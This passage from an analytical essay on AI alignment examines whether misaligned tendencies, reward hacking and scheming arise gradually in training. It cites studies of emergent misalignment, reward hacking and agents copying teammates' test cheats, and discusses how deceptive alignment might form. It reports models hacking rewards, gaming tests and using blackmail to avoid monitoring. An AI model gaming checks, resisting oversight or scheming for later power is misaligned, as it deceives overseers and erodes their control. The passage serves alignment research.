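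Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, used a finer measure, generating 50 or 100 answers to each test question and analysing the ratings themselves instead of counting how many fell below a threshold. For most combinations of model and training data, misalignment rose by about the same amount each time the training loss halved, which is a logarithmic curve with no jump. But in some cases the loss fell so quickly at the start that the curve shows little about the stages in between.

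Zhang and colleagues also varied how the size of the training steps changed over time, hoping to find a run that learned the risky advice just as well but stayed better aligned. No run did so by a meaningful margin. We would expect this if becoming broadly misaligned lowered the training loss a little at each stage. But the result is also compatible with misalignment being a side effect of learning the advice, without itself lowering the loss.

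The timing looks different in Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*. They fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and compared each with a copy fine-tuned on secure code. Only two models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, became misaligned in both of their runs. In the seven runs where misalignment appeared, the models had learned on average 93% of the coding task by the last checkpoint before the difference in misalignment between the two copies became detectable. In one run of DeepSeek-V3.1, this difference stayed near zero until step 8 of 40 and then grew sharply.

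Training could still have been reinforcing misalignment, even though it appeared after the model scored 93% on writing insecure code. The loss can keep falling after a skill looks complete, as the model gives the training answers ever higher probabilities. Misalignment also seems to start late partly because Schreiber and Goldstein dated it by the first statistically significant difference. Wang and colleagues had found the toxic persona feature more active in a model whose misalignment score was still zero.

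The same kind of tendency can also seem to appear early or late, depending on how closely the training task resembles the test. When Schreiber and Goldstein used reckless medical advice instead of code, all 12 models became misaligned, after learning only about 39% of the task on average. Many of the test questions concern harm and safety, so they are much closer to medical recklessness than to code.

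Schreiber and Goldstein also tested truthfulness, which fell without a delay in some runs. In one run of the base version of DeepSeek-V3.1, the model became less truthful almost in step with learning to write insecure code. In most of the affected runs, the model learned to write insecure code before it became less truthful. Both patterns occurred under the same training method, so neither gradual nor sudden appearance describes all of these runs.

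### Reward hacking, and what rises with it

In the studies of emergent misalignment above, the model copied bad answers that somebody had written, but in reinforcement learning it has to produce the bad behaviour itself before training can strengthen it. The main example is reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting flaws in the grading instead of doing the task. For instance, a model might make a program exit before any tests run. In November 2025, Anthropic researchers reported that models that learned to hack their rewards in coding tasks also became broadly misaligned.

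Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced this effect with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They trained it on 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests and hints about how to cheat. They then tested it for misalignment in other situations, including one where it could use blackmail to stop a company from installing a system that would monitor it. Misalignment rose alongside reward hacking during the 24 steps of training, but not in runs where the model never learned to hack. The curves are averages over a few runs, so they do not show whether misalignment or reward hacking changed first in any particular run.

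Nothing in the training directly rewarded blackmail. A model that is generally willing to break rules might try more hacks and so earn more reward, which would indirectly reinforce its misalignment. But misalignment was not necessary for learning to hack. When the researchers added an instruction describing reward hacking as acceptable in this setting, the models still learned to hack, yet ended up about as well aligned as models that never did. Two tendencies can therefore increase together even when only one of them is needed to raise the reward.

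Jose and Stastny then tried to achieve the same protection in advance. They trained models on about 56,000 artificial documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find and fix flaws. The models then expressed approval of reward hacking when asked about it, even under pressure to change their answers. During later reinforcement learning, they learned reward hacking faster and became more misaligned than models that had not been trained on the documents. So a model's stated attitudes at one checkpoint can be a poor guide to what further training will do.

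The timing of reward hacking depends partly on chance. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) collected 325 reinforcement learning runs in which small Qwen3 models solved coding problems with a loophole. It defined onset as the first step at which at least half of the model's attempts exploited the loophole. Onset varied between repeated runs with the same settings, and a model that hacked more often at the start could take longer to reach it. The order of the problems, the number of attempts at each one and the size of the training steps also affected the timing of onset.

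Even so, a simple simulation could predict when onset would usually occur. For each problem, it tracks the chances of a correct answer, a hack or anything else, then draws some attempts at random and adjusts the chances according to the results. Deng and colleagues fitted the simulation to ten runs of a 600-million-parameter model and used it to predict runs of a 4-billion-parameter model under eight new sets of conditions. The predicted median onset was off by 11.3% on average, whereas the median of five real runs under the same conditions was off by 23.5%.

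Hacking takes over in the simulation because each successful hack can make later hacks more likely, including on other problems. Growth is therefore slow while hacks are rare and fast once they are common, even though no rule switches hacking on at a particular point. This is good evidence that a rapid takeover can come from many small rewarded steps, but it only concerns a simple trick that the model could already find by chance.

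The measured onset of a tendency also depends on the thresholds researchers choose. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses 12 pairs of thresholds and gives the onset of each hack as an interval, because models learned to exploit the grader gradually. Models tended to exploit a grader's bias towards a certain tone or choice of words early in training, and a bias towards answers that praise themselves later.

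### Do values follow the training data in proportion?

If a tendency comes in degrees, we might expect more training examples that favour it to strengthen it proportionally. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, tested this with American survey questions that two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, usually answer differently. They built 11 sets of training data, with the share of answers from the first group rising from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 points. They used these sets to train three models that had previously learned only to predict text.

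On questions that the training data covered, the models exaggerated the majority view by about 12 percentage points on average, so a mix with 70% Democratic answers might produce a model that sided with Democrats 82% of the time. On questions that the data did not cover, the models' preferences shifted as one group's share of the data rose from 30% to 70% and changed little outside that range. When the models reasoned before answering the covered questions, their agreement with each group rose almost linearly with that group's share of the data.

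Part of the exaggeration comes from counting only a model's most probable answer. If a model gives the Democratic answer a probability of 60% on every question, it agrees with Democrats 100% of the time by this measure. Liu and colleagues repeated the analysis with the full probabilities and found less exaggeration, but some remained. The models' preferences therefore come in degrees, although the degree is not simply the share of examples in the data.

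The order of training matters too. A second round of training on example answers could remove any earlier preference if the new data were roughly balanced, but direct preference optimisation on balanced data left the preference mostly intact. With that method, a model with a strong preference needed a clear majority of opposing examples to become neutral.

Models with the same preference at the end of training could also differ in how firmly they held it, which their answers at the final checkpoint alone would not show. In one test, the researchers told models to disregard earlier instructions and give the other side's answer. Among models that favoured Democrats after two stages of training, those that had been neutral after the first stage switched 39% of the time, compared with 14% for those that had favoured Democrats all along.

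*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tracked when such preferences change. The researchers trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models on example conversations and repeatedly asked them about 11 topics, including immigration and abortion. Most of the change came very early in training. In one Llama model trained on real chatbot conversations, the share of neutral answers about immigration rose by 38 percentage points and was close to its peak after 9% of training. But the researchers saved a checkpoint only every 500 steps in that experiment, so a change that looks immediate may have built up over hundreds of small updates.

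The next stage of training, in which models learn from pairs of better and worse answers, usually changed the models' values much less, with exceptions such as a 27-point rise in supportive answers about climate change under one method. Bhatia and colleagues attributed the general stability to the data. The better and worse answers in a standard dataset express nearly the same values, so training a model to prefer the better ones provides little signal to change its values. When they built pairs with clearly different values, the same kind of training did change the values the models expressed. The earlier stability was therefore mostly due to the weak training signal, and had little to do with how hard the values were to change.

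### Tendencies that were there before

By the time fine-tuning begins, earlier training has already shaped the model. *Countdown-Code* (2026) points out that large studies of reward hacking leave open whether reinforcement learning creates the behaviour or amplifies something already learned from text prediction and training on examples. If the behaviour was already there, a sudden rise during reinforcement learning may be weak evidence about how it first developed.

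Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, found that reward models, which developers train on human preferences and then use to grade other models' answers, can inherit value biases from the language models they are built on. The researchers had ten leading reward models score every word in their vocabularies as a one-word answer to many variants of the question of what the greatest thing ever is. Reward models built on Google's Gemma tended to favour words about relationships, such as "love", while those built on Meta's Llama put relatively more weight on words about individual achievement and choice, such as "freedom". The underlying language models showed the same difference, including the versions that had only learned to predict text.

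Christian and colleagues trained two reward models, one on Llama and one on Gemma, with the same data and settings to see how the gap between them changed during training. The gap was widest at the start and narrowed over the first four checkpoints, which were 1,000 steps apart. It levelled off about a third of the way through training without closing. In further experiments, training on around 100,000 comparisons between answers removed most of the gap between Llama and Gemma, but both still differed from a third family, Qwen.

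Inherited tendencies like these can affect which new ones training reinforces. If developers train a chatbot with a Llama-based reward model, answers that stress freedom may score slightly higher than they would with a Gemma-based one, even though both reward models learned from the same human judgements. Training could then reinforce a half-formed tendency in the chatbot with one reward model but not the other.

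In a study of emergent misalignment, Zhang and colleagues used a model's activations on test questions before any harmful fine-tuning to predict how harmful its answers would be afterwards. The activations predicted between 20% and 50% of the variation across questions, and the rest depended on other factors, including the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning seems to act on differences between questions that already exist in the model. Some of what appears at the first few fine-tuning checkpoints may therefore have developed gradually while the model was learning to predict text, before anyone was testing for it.

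## Do scattered tendencies merge into one consistent goal?

Some AI safety researchers accept that training first builds scattered, context-dependent tendencies, but expect these to merge as a system becomes more capable. This is probably the most serious objection to the graded view, because a description that fits a maze agent or a current chatbot might not fit the systems people worry about most. The tendencies might merge because a capable system reflects on its impulses and adopts a principle that explains them, because training replaces many special rules with one compact planner, or because inconsistency harms a system too much to last.

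### Reflecting on impulses

*Value Formation* (Ruthenis, 2022) gives a detailed account of how reflection could unify an agent's goals, and accepts much of shard theory. The agent starts with many simple rules of the form "in this situation, do that", which together earn at least half of the available reward. Its surroundings are too varied for fixed rules, and training has just added a general planner. Given a model of the world and a desired outcome, the planner looks for actions that would produce it.

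Ruthenis expects training to connect this planner to the existing rules rather than aim it directly at the reward. Connecting it to the rules is a smaller change that helps immediately. For example, a rule that made the agent look around after a strange noise can now trigger a search for places where a predator might hide. Aiming the planner at the reward would bypass the rules, which contain practical knowledge the planner cannot access, so the score would fall. Building a precise representation of the reward would also take many steps, and the planner would not help until the last one. Ruthenis uses this point, itself an irreducible-complexity argument, to explain why the agent's goals start out scattered.

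Later the planner examines the rules themselves. Ruthenis imagines someone camping in a forest who feels alarmed by crunching sounds at night without knowing why. On reflection, she realises that the alarm protects her from ambush, so she starts to watch for odd smells and moving grass as well. She may then infer that avoiding ambushes serves a broader goal, such as staying alive. Ruthenis calls this value compilation. When two goals both serve a further outcome, the agent adopts that outcome and stops caring about the original two for their own sake. For example, a vain man who grew up with expensive cars and silk pillows concludes that he really values status, and would now happily swap the cars and pillows for yachts and champagne.

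Some goals can't merge because they have nothing in common. Ruthenis gives the example of a person's taste in fruit and her opinion of the Oxford comma, which she can only weigh against each other if they conflict. The result may therefore be a short list of goals instead of one. It can also depend on the order of events. Someone who lives in a country with few spiders, and enjoys pictures of them and facts about them, may decide that she likes spiders. If she had lived among spiders from the start, her fear of being near them would have counted too, and she might have decided otherwise.

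If Ruthenis is right, an agent could acquire a goal that, according to the irreducible-complexity argument, training cannot build. Value compilation can produce a goal without changing the parameters, just as a model can work out a rule within one conversation, so training does not have to reward each step towards the goal.

Turner, one of the originators of shard theory, praised the essay but saw no reason for the rules to lose control of the planner. He suspects that general planning grows out of rules that use planning machinery, and expects shards to keep directing it as they become more general. On this view, a shard that cares about people would not support a plan in which people die, however well the plan fitted some abstract principle. Ruthenis answered that the planner would find gaps in what the shard objects to and exploit them to satisfy the other shards. They disagree about whether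 the planner serves the shards or has its own drive to merge them. Ruthenis thinks training instils such a drive because a merged goal works better in unfamiliar surroundings. For that to happen, even a weak drive to merge would have to increase reward, and nobody has shown that it does.

Human reflection gives some support to each view. People revise their moral rules in search of a principle, but *Value systematization*, an essay on how values become coherent, points out that they rarely feel the need to systematise their taste in food. It adds that AI systems may systematise their values much less than humans do. Ruthenis also allows that some people deliberately stop partway. Someone may keep an absolute rule against killing even after concluding that its purpose is to reduce deaths, and hardly anyone would trade a loved one for a "better" one. So reflection can leave particular attachments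 in place. Carlsmith puts humans, who reflect a great deal, somewhere in the middle between clean and messy goals.

### One planner instead of many rules

Belrose and Pope argued that a goal slot would be an inefficient design. One counterargument is that training tends to favour compact solutions. Large networks have enough parameters to memorise their training data, but they usually learn more compact patterns that also work on new data. A general planner can replace many special rules, so training should favour it too.

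Suppose a special rule takes 1,000 numbers to store, a planner without any goals takes 50,000, and each goal given to the planner takes another 100.

| Number of tasks | Special rules | Planner with a goal for each task | Planner with one goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20,000 | 52,000 | 50,100 |
| 100 | 100,000 | 60,000 | 50,100 |
| 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 150,000 | 50,100 |

The planner becomes the more compact option at 56 tasks. With 100 tasks, sharing a planner saves 40,000 numbers, and merging the goals saves only another 9,900. The goals can be merged only if one goal leads to the right behaviour in every task. These figures are invented, but in any case like this, compression favours a shared planner before it favours a single goal.

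Belrose objected that nobody had defined "search" precisely enough to show that it is compact for a neural network, and suspected that networks are biased either against it or only towards harmless forms of it. The defender of the compression argument conceded that no good formal definition exists yet, and doubted that a general internal search is compact in current types of network. The argument is therefore a forecast about future designs. Belrose and Pope also argued that developers usually do better by training a whole network at once than by assembling separate modules. The defender had a good answer to this, which was that evolution also shaped whole organisms, and they still developed separate organs.

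The argument also compares finished designs, so it doesn't resolve Lang's doubt about how reward could turn habits into planning. A planner that is 10% built may not outperform the rules the network already has, although the Sokoban agents show that training can overcome this difficulty in at least one game.

### Losing by one's own standards

An agent that prefers a gem to a shell, a coin to a gem, and a shell to a coin can lose money by following its preferences. If it starts with a shell and pays a penny for each swap it likes, it buys a gem, then a coin, then the original shell. It ends up three pence poorer and has gained nothing, even by its own standards. Coherence arguments generalise from cases like this. They aim to show that an agent that avoids all such losses must act as if it were maximising the average value of a utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome. According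 to the forum post *What are we assuming about utility functions?*, the pressures towards such behaviour seem to grow roughly with capability.

Turner does not think the arguments imply that an agent tries to maximise one thing everywhere. Turner sees a utility function as more like a yardstick that an agent uses in certain contexts to settle trade-offs, such as between a chance to eat ice cream and a chance to make diamonds. An agent can trade these off at a steady rate and still have two goals.

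An agent can also coherently want different things in different places. Suppose a child prefers juice to a ball in the kitchen, and a ball to juice in the garden. Her preferences contain no cycle if "juice in the kitchen" and "juice in the garden" count as separate outcomes. If they count as the same outcome, someone could walk her back and forth and charge her for a swap each time. The coherence argument therefore depends on which outcomes count as the same. If any distinction is allowed, almost anything maximises some utility function, as the same forum post acknowledges. Even an agent that twitches at random maximises a function that assigns the highest value to exactly those twitches.

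An inconsistency also has to reduce reward during training before gradient descent can respond to it. A network with circular preferences loses no reward if nobody offers it the circular series of trades. An agent that manages money or time over long tasks will lose reward through inconsistency more often, so training on long tasks should remove more of its inconsistencies. It would start with those that reduce reward the most and could leave the ones that barely affect it.

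### Choices that fit a ranking

The best-known evidence that language models develop unified values comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They gave 23 models pairs drawn from 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. The model had to answer "A" or "B". The researchers asked each question several times and in both orders, and recorded how often the model chose each outcome. They then looked for numbers that would explain these choices through the formula

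$$P(x \text{ over } y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

Here $\mu$ is the average value of an outcome to the model, $\sigma^2$ is how much that value varies from one answer to the next, and $\Phi$ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given point. If the average is 1 for $x$ and 0 for the other outcome, and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose $x$ 84% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues measured coherence by how well the fitted numbers predicted choices not used in the fitting.

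Predictions were more accurate for larger models. The researchers also looked for cycles among sets of three outcomes. Choosing at random within each pair would produce cycles in a quarter of these sets, but the largest models produced them in fewer than 1%. In larger models, a simple classifier could estimate an outcome's value from the activations. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-valued option more than 60% of the time.

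These rankings changed little in GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini when the researchers translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors or put the questions after long stretches of code. However, in all of these variations, the models still had to choose between two outcomes.

Mazeika and colleagues also removed some context-dependence by averaging over both orders of the options. Some models tend to pick "A" or "B" regardless of the options, and averaging makes such a model look indifferent. The researchers argue that favoring one letter is how models express indifference when they have to choose. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, treat order as a test of coherence. They found that models' choices were coherent about economic content but sensitive to an option's position and to the other options offered. A model can have a stable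 ranking on average even if irrelevant details decide many of its individual choices.

GPT-4o's choices implied that it valued lives in some countries more than lives in others, although its answers to direct questions may contradict this. Mazeika and colleagues take the choices to reveal an underlying value system. Schwitzgebel's Geraldine suggests another description, in which the model has one tendency in forced choices and a different one in conversation, and neither is more genuine.

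Even if a single ranking predicted all of a model's choices, that would not show that its tendencies had merged. A maze agent could have separate pulls towards coins, gems and shells, with strengths 3, 2 and 1, and always follow the strongest pull available. It would never make circular choices, and a ranking of the three objects would predict everything it did. But none of its components would store that ranking, and the three pulls could have developed at different times for different reasons. Its choices are coherent as long as the strengths of the pulls stay the same. *another argument against maximizer centric alignment* makes a related distinction between an agent that people can describe well as maximising utility and one that has an explicit utility function from the moment it is switched on.

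The classifier results are some evidence that larger models have such a function inside them, but they do not settle the question. They show that the information is present, which would also be true if a model simply knew how desirable people generally consider each outcome. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models' rankings resemble each other more, and suspect that similar training data is the cause.

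### Do the rankings guide behaviour?

A unified goal should affect what a model does as well as what it picks from a list. Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested this in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They first repeated the ranking procedure on seven models and predicted 94.4% of the held-out choices. Then they asked each model to write essays, translations, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures for a competition. They told the model in the prompt that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's entry won. The outcome came from the top third of that model's ranking in one version of the prompt and from the bottom third in the other.

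A panel of AI judges, which could not see the promised outcomes, preferred the entry with the higher-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, no better than chance. When Zhou and Ackerman added a plea for the model's best effort, the judges preferred the resulting entry 76.8% of the time, so the models could do better and the judges could tell when they did. Promising to fund something clearly harmful made entries worse, and they won only 40.5% of comparisons with entries that had no sponsor.

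The models may not have believed in the sponsor, and many people would write equally good essays for a favourite charity and for one they cared little about. The result also doesn't rule out some other unified goal, such as doing whatever the user asks. But it is strong evidence that a ranking obtained from forced choices is not a goal that the models pursue whenever they can.

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made 20 models start work on the tasks they chose. On questions modelled on Quora's, more capable models had fewer circular preferences (correlation −0.67). The correlation weakened to −0.60 when the researchers excluded models that strongly favoured one position in the list of options. For a set of professional tasks, the correlation after the same exclusion was only −0.25, which could easily be chance with 13 models. Wang and colleagues prefer to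 keep the excluded models, because a habit of picking the first option is incoherent whatever causes it. That is fair, but a model can lose this habit without its values becoming any more unified.

The same researchers gave the models free time. When the models could only write, they produced very similar essays, and a separate model labelled 84% of them "contemplative". When they also had a computer and web access, they chose different activities. For example, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro drew mathematical patterns, while OpenAI's GPT 5.4 read astronomy news. We can therefore predict little about what models will do with tools from what they write when left alone. Wang and colleagues also describe another 2026 study, by Huang and colleagues, in which different models stated almost identical values but often acted inconsistently with them.

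Even two kinds of written answer from the same model can reveal different values. Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, gave models from five families 1,360 everyday dilemmas, such as whether a woman should disclose her health status. They tested the models before and after the training that turns them into assistants. In the short format, the model chose one of two actions, and the researchers inferred which of 301 values it favoured, such as honesty or privacy. In the long format, it wrote 5, 10 or 20 arguments, putting its most important values first.

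The values from short and long answers correlated only weakly, and rankings based on five arguments also differed from those based on 10 or 20. Assistant training improved consistency only modestly. Some of the mismatch probably comes from the method, since choosing an action and ordering arguments are different tasks. But one model, OLMo, ranked values inconsistently even when it answered the same dilemmas repeatedly in the same format. All of the models had between 7 and 9 billion parameters, so the study does not contradict the finding that larger models are more coherent.

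### The same model, alone and in a team

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) provides striking recent evidence of context-dependence. Most of its 17 experiments used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The agents had instructions not to write code that treated the test cases specially, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task as specified.

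When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Other agents worked in teams and could read the code their teammates had submitted. Of those who saw that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. All the agents had the same model parameters and the same rule against cheating.

Behaviour this variable could come from a single goal. An agent that always wants the system to accept its work might avoid cheating when it expects rejection, and start cheating once it learns that the system accepts cheats. One finding fits this explanation well. When Vaid told lone agents that the system accepts any code that passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 in teams that had an empty record and no such message.

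Other findings fit a single goal less well. A note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat reduced copying only from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, but 59 of the 172 agents who saw the rejected code still cheated. Showing lone agents an anonymous working cheat raised the number who cheated from 4 to 12 out of 60, so some agents may have needed only an example to work from. In a team whose record did not label the cheat as accepted, a warning from an honest teammate cut the number of agents who cheated from 54 to 18 out of 84. Several tendencies, such as following rules, copying teammates and passing tests, explain this pattern more easily than a single goal does.

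Agents also cheated more often when the record contained more accepted cheats. With zero, one and three accepted cheats in the record, 17%, 58% and 68% of gpt-5.6-terra agents cheated, as did 9%, 86% and 94% of gpt-4.1 agents. Cheating also depended on the task. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one, but on a second problem none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

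Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. So a model can behave consistently across contexts that push other models in opposite directions. This consistency could come from one overriding goal or from a tendency to follow rules that was strong enough in every condition Vaid tried. In another 2026 study that Vaid mentions, the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. Consistency in one set of programming problems may therefore not extend to another.

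### Can small rewarded steps unify a goal?

Gradient descent can build a general tendency out of specific ones if the same behaviour earns reward in many contexts. Sips of juice in many rooms made the carton matter more to the baby than any one room in this way. Suppose a maze agent's tendency to go for coins is likewise the sum of a shared number and a number for the current wall colour, and each reward raises both numbers by the same amount. After one reward in each of ten colours, the tendency has risen 91% as much in an eleventh colour as in the familiar ones. The agent has become more unified, and it earned some reward at every step of the change.

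Now suppose that going for coins earns a reward with five of the colours and an equal penalty with the other five. The updates to the shared number cancel out, and the agent learns a separate response to each colour. Training merges tendencies where it rewards the same behaviour in every case, and otherwise keeps them separate. Developers want both results in a chatbot. It should be accurate about medicine and history alike, but it should write threats for a villain in a novel and not in a letter to a customer.

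Reinforcement learning seems able to produce very broad tendencies. In *Greed Is Learned*, Che and Wu (2026) trained agents that could see a measure of their own payoff, such as a balance or a score. The agents learned to chase the displayed payoff at the expense of the real task, even in subjects absent from their training. This tendency is more unified than a separate habit for each subject, but it still depends on a visible payoff to trigger it.

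Current models face a practical obstacle to unifying their tendencies through reflection. Ruthenis observes that a person who lives by a new principle for a while forms new habits around it, whereas in a network whose parameters no longer change, the principle is only a passing thought. One of Vaid's experiments shows how quickly the effects of experience can fade. After seeing a cheat accepted on one problem, 70% of agents cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents who had seen no cheat. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figure was 39%.

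Further training could make a general principle last after a model works it out during a long task. If acting on the principle earned a high reward, reinforcement learning would make the whole chain of reasoning more likely, including the principle at the end, even if none of the earlier steps would have earned a reward alone. Later training could strengthen the principle directly, until the model acted on it without working it out again.

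## Is scheming a goal that works only when complete?

Scheming looks like the best candidate for a goal that training cannot reach in small steps. A schemer performs well in training to gain power later, which requires at least three things. It must have a beyond-episode goal, meaning that it cares about what happens after the current training episode ends. It must have situational awareness, which here means knowing that developers are training it and that training could change its goals. And it must infer that performing well now will help it achieve its goal later. An agent that lacks any one of these has no reason to scheme, so the three seem to combine like the parts that were multiplied to give the maze agent's output.

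A model can be a schemer to some extent. Carlsmith considered a model somewhat more capable than humans, with coherent goals and situational awareness, trained on varied long tasks using the usual methods of 2023. He estimated a chance of about 25% that such a model would perform well "in substantial part" to gain power for itself or other AI systems. A model that fits this description could also have other reasons to perform well.

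### From gold coins now to gold coins forever

The gold-coin example comes from Hubinger's talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022). Early in training, an agent learns rough substitutes for what its developers want, such as going for anything that sets off its imperfect coin detector. As it learns about the world, its understanding of what they want eventually becomes more accurate than its own goals. Gradient descent could raise the score by correcting the substitutes, or by making the agent aim at whatever the developers want, but Hubinger expects both to take many corrections. He calls making the agent care about gold coins for all time a "short and simple modification", after which the agent would use its existing planning ability to score well in pursuit of that goal.

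Carlsmith asks whether gradient descent could "notice" the benefit of this change. A small example shows what the answer depends on. Suppose an agent likes all gold objects, but training rewards only coins. In one episode it can take a coin or a gold cupcake, and the cupcake is worth 1 unit more to it. The agent knows that if it takes the cupcake, training will change its taste. If it takes the coin, its taste will survive and it will collect gold worth 100 units when training ends, $n$ episodes later. It multiplies the value of that later gold by $\gamma^n$, where $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1 and a higher $\gamma$ means a longer time horizon. Its chance of taking the coin is

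$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(100\gamma^n - 1)}}$$

| $\gamma$ | Chance of taking the coin if training ends in 10 episodes | Chance if training ends in 1,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% | 27% |
| 0.5 | 29% | 27% |
| 0.7 | 86% | 27% |
| 0.99 | 100% | 27% |
| 0.999 | 100% | 100% |

If training ends soon, a moderately longer horizon earns more reward. If it ends after 1,000 episodes, raising the discount factor $\gamma$ from 0 to 0.99 makes almost no difference, and the slope at 0.9 is less than $10^{-41}$. Carlsmith notes that a slightly longer horizon may not help if training can still modify the model throughout that horizon.

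A longer time horizon can also reduce the reward. Carlsmith imagines a model that has five minutes to solve a maths problem but spends them writing a letter urging the world to solve it sometime in the next century, behaviour that training would penalise.

The result changes if the agent already has a weak long-term goal and training increases its influence. Suppose the agent cares mainly about the current episode but gives a small weight $w$ to gold over all time, however distant. Replacing $\gamma^n$ with $w$ in the formula gives a 27% chance of taking the coin when $w$ is zero, 50% when it is 0.01, 73% when it is 0.02 and 98% when it is 0.05. Every small increase in $w$ earns more reward, regardless of how long training lasts.

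Carlsmith raises this possibility himself. A long-term curiosity drive might arise among many other drives and lead to a little scheming. Gradient descent could then devote more and more of the model's resources to it, because each increase would raise the reward. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) describes motives in general as gaining influence gradually through reinforcement, much as shard theory does. When asked whether an agent could gradually replace its proxy goals with the aim of doing what its developers want, Hubinger similarly said that a new circuit could start to influence the agent's choices and slowly displace the older ones.

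This kind of growth requires either a long-term goal that already influences behaviour at least slightly or a small parameter change that would create such a goal. If the man who mostly wants to spend time with his family already cares faintly about the distant future, a tiny change to his synapses could strengthen that concern.

Carlsmith also warns against trusting intuition here, since a similar intuition led some people to think that eyes could not evolve. That is a good reason not to be confident that scheming is unreachable. But while Nilsson and Pelger described a series of small, helpful steps leading to the eye, nobody has described such a series from a short-term goal to a scheming one in a real network.

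### Which parts would training build anyway?

The agent in the example already understood its situation. To drop that assumption, let $k$, between 0 and 1, measure how far the agent takes the later payoff into account when it chooses, and replace $w$ with $wk$. If $w$ and $k$ are both zero, a small increase in either one alone does not raise reward. If $k$ is 0.9, the first small increase in $w$ does. The argument that scheming is a conjunctive goal therefore depends on which of its parts training would build for other reasons.

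Situational awareness is the easiest part to explain, because predicting text already teaches a model how people train AI systems. Hubinger added that an agent that acts in the world plans better if it knows what it is, but he was less sure at what point text prediction alone would lead a model to realise that it is in training. This awareness comes in degrees, and Mallen and Shlegeris expect that capable models may know the general facts about their training but still struggle to tell whether they are in training, a test or real use.

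Inferring that good behaviour now can bring benefits later is ordinary planning. Job candidates and politicians do it all the time, and language models are trained on a great deal of text about them. A model that reasons in words can make the inference whenever it needs to, so training does not have to store it. But strategizing takes time that the model could have used for its task. Carlsmith thinks developers may be able to increase this disadvantage by giving models less time to think.

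A goal that extends beyond the episode is the hardest part of scheming to explain, but gradient descent may not have to build it by gradually extending a shorter-term goal. Carlsmith observes that goals may not come with time limits by default. A model that learns to solve maths problems in five minutes may still care about an unsolved problem after the five minutes are up. It may also measure time in words written or steps taken, which need not match the period that training covers. Developers also want models to have enough concern for the distant future to refuse to help with a bomb that will not go off for decades.

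In such cases there may be no time limit for gradient descent to remove. A long-term goal could survive without having earned any reward, like the delivery robot's attitude to puddles. It would still lead to scheming only if the model valued later power enough. Carlsmith gives the example of a model that can already solve its maths problem well enough, and so has little reason to take over the world to check its answer.

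### Two routes to the same schemer

If all the parts arise for other reasons, the irreducible-complexity argument is weak. The parts would come together much as the instructions for EQU did, and training could then reinforce the result. Carlsmith considers this route a real concern, although he thinks one of its weaker points is the assumption that a suitable long-term goal will arise.

Developers can also try to remove such a goal early. Before a model understands that it is in training, they can offer it a choice between coins now and more coins after the episode, and penalise it for waiting. At that stage, the model has no reason to hide its preference. But Carlsmith warns that developers may not think of every goal they need to test for, and may not know when situational awareness begins. A model could also form a long-term goal later, perhaps by reflecting on what it really wants.

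The incrementalism objection is much stronger if training has to create the long-term goal *because* it leads to scheming. Each step towards the goal must then raise the reward, and it competes with other changes that would do the same. For example, an agent that goes for round gold objects needs only a small correction to go for gold coins, and a model with a slightly wrong idea of honesty could learn a better one. Carlsmith expects ordinary training to leave a model fairly close to corrected goals like these, and further from scheming if its goals are messy.

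Many goals would lead to scheming, so one of them may be close to the goal a model already has. Carlsmith compares this to a man with ten Mexican and a hundred Chinese restaurants within ten miles of his house. The nearest restaurant is probably Chinese, unless the Chinese ones are all in the same distant neighbourhood. Scheming goals may be clustered like this, because a model with a short-term goal would have to develop a longer time horizon to acquire any of them.

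In the cupcake example, raising $w$ from zero to 0.01 affects the agent's choice exactly as much as removing its preference for cupcakes. Whether gradient descent changes $w$ or the preference more depends on how strongly each responds to small changes in the network's parameters. Nobody has measured this for a real scheming goal.

### A weak tendency that grew

Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026), in *Training Natural Schemers*, tested what happens when a model already has the parts of scheming. They gave an open model, Kimi K2.6, several traits that they thought ordinary training could produce, including a wish to help as many people as possible over time, a view of rules as means to an end, and knowledge of how oversight works. None of the examples they used to instill these traits showed a model behaving differently when someone was watching.

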